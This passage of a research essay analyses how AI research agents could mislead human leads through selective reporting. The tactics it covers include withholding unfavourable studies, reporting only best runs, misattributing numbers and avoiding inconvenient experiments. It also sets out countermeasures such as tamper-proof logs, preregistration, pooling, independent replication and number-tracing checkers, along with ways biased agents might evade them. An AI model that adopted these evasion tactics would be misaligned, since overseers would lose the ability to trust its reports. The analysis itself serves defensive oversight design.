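Prior knowledge can protect agents from the propagandist. In Dhayalkar's study, groups of Llama, Mistral and Gemma-2 agents rejected popular myths while remaining fairly confident in true statements. That protection will be weaker for a new alignment method, because no model has learned about it in training. Strong models may also resist being swayed by repetition if the pipeline labels which reports share a source. Opus 5.5 and Sol's accurate handling of independent reports suggests this, though that result doesn't cover copies.

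Some models tend to move away from a colleague's view, which makes a propagandist's effect harder to predict. In Dhayalkar's simulations, committed agents usually produced disagreement instead of winning everyone over. That would frustrate a propagandist who needs the whole team to accept a false conclusion. But a propagandist who defends the current method may only need to create doubt, because a developer whose agents can't agree on a new method will probably keep using the old one.

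## Ways to correct for selective reporting

The readers in Weatherall and colleagues' model don't consider what they haven't seen. A reader who suspects selective reporting and knows how many studies there were can do much better by treating missing reports as evidence too.

### What a missing report is worth

Suppose a propagandist runs a ten-run study of B and reports it only if failures outnumber successes. The propagandist will withhold the study about 74% of the time if B's success rate is 55%, but only about 50% of the time if it is 45%. A withheld study is therefore evidence that B is the better treatment. It raises the reader's log-odds for that claim by ln(0.738/0.496), or about 0.40, which almost exactly cancels the effect of a reported study with four successes.

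A reader who treats the absence of a report as evidence in this way gains 0.14 on average from each of the propagandist's studies, while a reader who takes the reports at face value loses 0.16. A reader who saw every study in full would gain 0.20.

When the propagandist reports single runs, a reader who knows the total number of runs can work out the whole record. If the propagandist did 50 runs and reported 23 failures, the other 27 must have been successes. The same tactic harms a trusting reader more than any other. The table compares the two readers for a propagandist with 50 runs and a true success rate of 55%.

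| How the propagandist divides 50 runs | Average change in log-odds, trusting reader | Average change, reader who knows the number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 studies of 1 | −4.5 | +1.0 |
| 25 studies of 2 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| 10 studies of 5 | −1.4 | +0.8 |
| 5 studies of 10 | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| 2 studies of 25 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| 1 study of 50 | −0.2 | +0.6 |

All 50 runs together are worth 1.0 on average, so the second reader keeps more than 60% of the evidence in every row.

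This reader also has to know why reports go missing. Suppose an honest agent tests a method that is worse than the current one, and half of its ten-run studies are lost to computer crashes. Each surviving study lowers a reader's log-odds by 0.20 on average. If the reader assumes each lost study was a success the agent hid, and adds 0.40 for it, the reader will gradually come to believe in the worse method, the same error that trusting a dishonest agent can cause.

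Not knowing the number of studies is a bigger problem. Suppose an agent reports five ten-run studies with four successes each. If it ran only those five, they are evidence against B by about 7 to 1. If it ran ten, they are not evidence either way. If it ran twenty, they are evidence for B by more than 50 to 1, because an agent that ran that many studies should have found more bad results if B were worse.

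The agent could also have kept running studies until it had five unfavourable ones, however many that took. The number of reports then carries no information. If each study is a single run, the content of the reports carries none either, since every report would be a failure whichever hypothesis is true. A wary reader will ignore such an agent and won't be misled, but will also have to ignore an honest agent that saw five failures and can't prove that there were no other runs.

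The same reasoning applies to agents that report only their best result. Seven successes in ten runs would normally raise a reader's log-odds that B is better by 0.80, but only by 0.28 if the reader knows that this was the best of five studies. Six successes would normally support B mildly, but as the best of five studies they lower the log-odds by 0.69, because if B were better, at least one of the five would usually have had more than six successes.

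### Why a suspected agent may have to reveal everything

So far the propagandist has stuck to one rule while the reader worked it out. Economists have studied what happens when the propagandist anticipates the reader's suspicion. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) helped to establish the classic case, in which a salesman knows how good his product is and can prove what he says, but may also say nothing. Buyers expect anything he leaves out to be unfavourable. Salesmen with the best products therefore disclose, which makes buyers think less of those who stay silent, so those with the next best products disclose too, a process economists call *unravelling*.

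Suppose an agent has completed one ten-run study of B and wants the reader to doubt B. The reader knows the study exists, and the agent can show or withhold it but not alter it. At first the agent withholds any study with five or more successes, and the reader adds 0.40 for silence. But a study with exactly five successes would add nothing, so the agent is better off showing it. Silence then implies at least six successes, which is worse for the agent, so the same reasoning applies to a study with exactly six, and so on.

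| What silence implies | Change in log-odds from silence | Change if the agent shows the weakest study in that range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more successes | +0.40 | 0 |
| 6 or more | +0.66 | +0.40 |
| 7 or more | +0.96 | +0.80 |
| 8 or more | +1.29 | +1.20 |
| 9 or more | +1.64 | +1.61 |
| 10 | +2.01 | +2.01 |

In every row but the last, showing the weakest study hurts the agent less than staying silent. The agent therefore ends up showing everything, without being forced to, except perhaps a perfect ten, which the reader can infer from the silence.

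Unravelling depends on conditions that many pipelines don't meet. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) lists three reasons it can fail. The reader may be unsure what the sender has to disclose, disclosure may be costly, or the sender may be unable to prove enough.

Uncertainty about whether the agent ran a study is enough to stop the process. If the reader thinks there is an even chance that the agent never ran one, silence adds at most 0.18 to the reader's log-odds. Reporting six successes would add 0.40, so an agent with that result will keep quiet. Even if the reader is 90% sure that the study exists, the agent can safely hide seven or more successes.

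Incomplete proof is probably the most serious obstacle for research agents. Even an honest agent, like the sender in Lou's model, can't prove that nothing is missing. An agent that did five runs can point to the files from all five, but it can't use them to prove that there wasn't a sixth.

Unravelling also requires readers to draw conclusions from what a sender leaves out. Dai and colleagues define a reader's *naive belief* as the one the reader would hold if the disclosed experiments were the only ones the sender had run. Weatherall and colleagues' readers always hold their naive belief, so a propagandist has no reason to disclose unfavourable results to them.

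In *Covert learning and disclosure*, the sender starts out knowing no more than the reader and decides how much to find out. What she can prove later affects what she chooses to learn, and some arrangements lead her to learn the truth and reveal all of it. The developer of an automated pipeline can choose such an arrangement because they decide what the system records.

### Recording every run

The most direct remedy is for the computing system to log each run automatically. A complete log deals with biased production because anyone can see which runs an agent left out. Even publishing only the number of runs per agent and per question would help a lot. This takes almost no effort, and the second reader in the 50-run example needed only that count and knowledge of how the propagandist selects which runs to report.

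The system has to open a log entry for each run when it starts, before anyone knows the score. If agents could add runs afterwards, they could add only those with favorable scores. The log also has to be stored where the agents can't edit it, as it was in the April study by Wen and colleagues.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research, most of them built on language models. Of these, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Some older systems kept better records. The "Robot Scientist" programme, which automated yeast genetics experiments two decades ago, recorded its hypotheses and the origin of its results in machine-readable form.

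Telling agents to report everything may not be enough. Asaria and colleagues cite an experiment on simulated markets in which enforced rules cut severe collusion among language-model agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a prompt telling them not to collude made no reliable difference. The experiment tested collusion rather than selective reporting, but like the enforced rules, an automatic log has an advantage over an instruction because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

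The main difficulty is reading the log, which may hold thousands of runs, but a human lead can check a random sample. In the nine-agent example, the biased agent hides 55% of its runs, so five runs drawn at random from its log have a 98% chance of including at least one unreported run. A mild bias that all the agents share is harder to find. If every agent drops 18% of its successes, about a tenth of all runs go unreported, and a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The lead would then need a larger sample to tell whether the omissions favour one side or are just careless.

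A log helps less against selective sharing, because the original results were already available. It doesn't help a lead who reads only the summary, unless a program compares the summary with the log.

### Fixing the plan in advance

A log records what an agent did, but it can't show which of several analyses the agent meant to run. Preregistration addresses this by having researchers commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. It has long been required for clinical trials. Psychologists adopted it after a large project found significant results in only 36% of its replications, compared with 97% of the original published studies.

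Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a form of preregistration for behavioural experiments in which the subjects are language models, as they are in much alignment research. Such experiments leave many choices open to researchers, who can try again in seconds for pennies. To show the danger, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The simulation covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong shift away from the number. A researcher could pick a few combinations and truthfully report the same effect in three unrelated models.

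Researchers fill in Vaccaro's template with the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the main outcome, the statistical test, and the rule for excluding malformed answers. If another model will grade the answers, they also have to specify that model and its prompt.

In the template, researchers also report how many prompts and models they tried during development. Suppose an agent tries 15 prompts and none has any real effect. At the usual 5% threshold, there is a 54% chance that at least one will look significant. If the agent then registers a prompt that looked significant and tests it on fresh data, the chance of another false positive is again 5%. But if one prompt produces a real effect and the other 14 don't, the fresh test will succeed, and only the pilot history will show how narrow the finding is.

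Preregistered studies in the social sciences tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Vaccaro takes this as early evidence that preregistration works. The evidence is suggestive, but researchers who choose to preregister may be more careful anyway.

Preregistration takes research agents little effort, because they can write a plan in minutes. In the August alignment study by Chen and colleagues, each agent already wrote a short paper before seeing its results. But an agent could also register hundreds of plans and report only on the one that worked, so a registry helps only if somebody checks for plans that never led to a report. A registry also doesn't show pilots that an agent ran beforehand and didn't mention, so preregistration works best together with a log.

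### Larger studies and pooled data

A pipeline that can't log everything can still reject very small studies. Splitting runs into small studies lets a propagandist mislead readers with fewer runs, so a minimum study size raises the number needed. With a success rate of 55%, a propagandist needs about 11 runs on average to lower a trusting reader's log-odds by 1 if the forum accepts single runs. The average rises to about 63 runs in studies of ten, 250 in studies of fifty and 600 in studies of a hundred.

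The rule doesn't stop anyone from withholding a whole study, and it also slows down honest agents. The agents in the August study trained about 1,600 models for half an hour each, or 800 hours in all. Ten runs per method would have taken 8,000 hours, or left time for only a tenth as many methods. Early in a project, most of those extra runs would be unnecessary, because most ideas fail badly enough for one run to show it. A pipeline could let agents explore with single runs and apply the rule only to results that will affect a decision.

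Pooling achieves much the same without requiring more work from any agent. Agents put their raw results into a common file, and the system reports only the total, which protects readers against a biased summariser. Suppose nine agents each post a ten-run study of a method that wins 55% of the time. There is a 93% chance that at least one study will favour the wrong side, and a biased summariser could pass that study on. If the system pools the 90 runs first, the chance that the total favours the wrong side is about one in seven.

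The agents must not be able to choose which runs go into the pool, or a biased agent will contribute only its failures. Pooled results that are poor by chance can also discourage everyone at once, a problem Zollman found in dense networks. A pipeline could avoid this by pooling results for its human leads while letting agents continue their own lines of work.

### Replication by agents who have never met the authors

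Replication can expose a misleading result even when the original records are incomplete. In Research City, the skeptics who retest other agents' findings never exchange messages with those agents. Asaria and colleagues cite evidence that AI critics tend to conform under peer pressure, which is a good reason to keep the two groups apart.

An independent retest can address a question the original study left open. An early lab found a small gain from building a language model out of a smaller trained one, but its paper left unclear whether the smaller model's training should count toward the compute budget. A lab not involved in that work proposed to rebuild the entire training process and count all the compute it used. The gain was then more than twice as large. This result was the basis for the claimed 30% saving in compute, which labs still dispute.

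The new lab had also prepared its training text from scratch, and its conventionally trained models scored very differently from those in the earlier paper. It therefore compared its new models only with its own conventional ones. Pooling the two labs' raw scores would have mixed the difference between their conventional models with the effect both labs were trying to measure.

Replicating a small effect reliably takes many runs. If a method wins 55% of comparisons, it will lose more comparisons than it wins in 26% of ten-run replications. Getting that figure below 5% takes about 270 runs per replication. A pipeline can't do this for every claim, so somebody has to choose which claims to retest, and that choice can also be biased.

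Skeptics can also become propagandists, because an agent that gets credit for refuting claims has a reason to report failed replications and leave out successful ones. Research City funds a retest before anyone knows the result, so the credit doesn't depend on the outcome, and it records negative results as contributions. It would also need to make sure skeptics publish successful replications.

Separation also doesn't stop a skeptic with the same weights from choosing the same flawed test. Using a different model for the skeptic, or having a human design the retest, would help somewhat.

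### Tracing each number to its run

Many errors in AI-written papers come from attaching a real number to the wrong experiment. Searching the agent's files for each reported number catches few of these errors, because the numbers are in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a search accepts 87–95% of misattributed numbers.

The researchers built a stricter checker that uses no language model. For each number in a paper, it finds candidate sources in the agent's result files and scores how well the surrounding text matches each one. It also checks similar numbers nearby to see whether the match could easily be a coincidence. The researchers fixed the rules before anyone labelled the claims by hand.

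The checker certified 85 claims, and human annotators agreed that 78 of them (92%) were traceable to the right source. On papers set aside for a final test, they agreed on 27 of 29 certified claims. The checker certified only about a quarter of the claims it examined. Annotators could also trace most of the claims it didn't certify (57% in one sample and 72% in another), so a missing certificate is grounds for checking a claim rather than rejecting it.

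A language model given the same evidence as Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker confirmed more of the genuine claims but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. They recommend using both. When they ran the checker on 99 papers, they found at least one agent whose headline numbers had passed the benchmark's official judge even though most of its numbers could not be traced.

Tracing a reported number to its source does not by itself stop selective reporting, because an agent that trains ten models and reports only the best one can still correctly cite the run that produced its number. To catch this, a checker would have to start from the log and list the runs that no report mentions. The repeated training runs in Epoch AI's InnovationEval would have stood out on such a list.

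### Keeping a record of who can be trusted

In Holman and Bruner's model, doctors protect themselves by learning to distrust a source with surprising results. A pipeline can use a similar rule only if its agents last long enough to build up a record. The principal investigators in Research City do, because each keeps the same identity, memory and list of past projects. An instance that shuts down after posting two results leaves too short a record to judge.

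When instances are interchangeable, it isn't obvious what a trust score should apply to. A score for each instance would reset every time an agent with a faulty prompt restarted, while a score for the whole model would let one faulty prompt lower the score of every copy. Scoring the combination of model, prompt and memory file seems more sensible, since any difference between copies would come from these.

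Research City bases an agent's reputation on the success of its projects, and Asaria and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a well-executed negative result should count as success. If it doesn't, agents will gain reputation by reporting their successes and hiding their failures. Basing reputation on how closely an agent's reports match its log would avoid this.

### Experiments that nobody runs

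The measures above address only experiments that someone ran or planned. An agent with a complete and accurate log can still mislead people by avoiding experiments that would count against its view, or by choosing uninformative ones, as Schöppl's biased researchers did.

Research City keeps a partial record of what its agents chose not to do. When the mayor announces a topic, an investigator who doesn't want to apply can write a document arguing against the work, and the system stores it. A lead could read these documents to see whether agents keep turning down the same sort of test, but they cover only topics the mayor announced.

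A pipeline could also ask other models to judge which experiments are worth running, as Research City does with its panel of three AI judges. Models have not been good at this so far. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had confident and clearly different views.

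The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the human preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and almost every model scored within the range that guessing could produce. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

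A judge that guesses wastes compute but doesn't favour a side. A consistent preference for one kind of proposal would be more worrying, and the results contain a hint of one. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about four of the other 18 right, worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it. Such a judge might reject a proposal that challenges the question, even though that is sometimes the most useful experiment.

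*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred proposals led to better research. The experts needed discussion to agree as often as they did. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals labelled with reviewers' scores, but it tests whether a method is sound rather than whether the work is worth doing.

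Models do better when someone else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat human experts at designing and interpreting experiments on a fixed problem. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, similarly found that in political science the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

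For now, this is a reason to let humans decide which questions a pipeline investigates and to give agents more freedom in how they investigate them. Human leads have their own biases and can't assess every proposal, so they could leave some of the choice to chance. Research City's design includes a lottery among proposals that score close to the funding line, for use when the judges can see applicants' reputations. A wider lottery would use more compute on weak ideas, but it would also fund some experiments that neither the agents nor their judges would have chosen.
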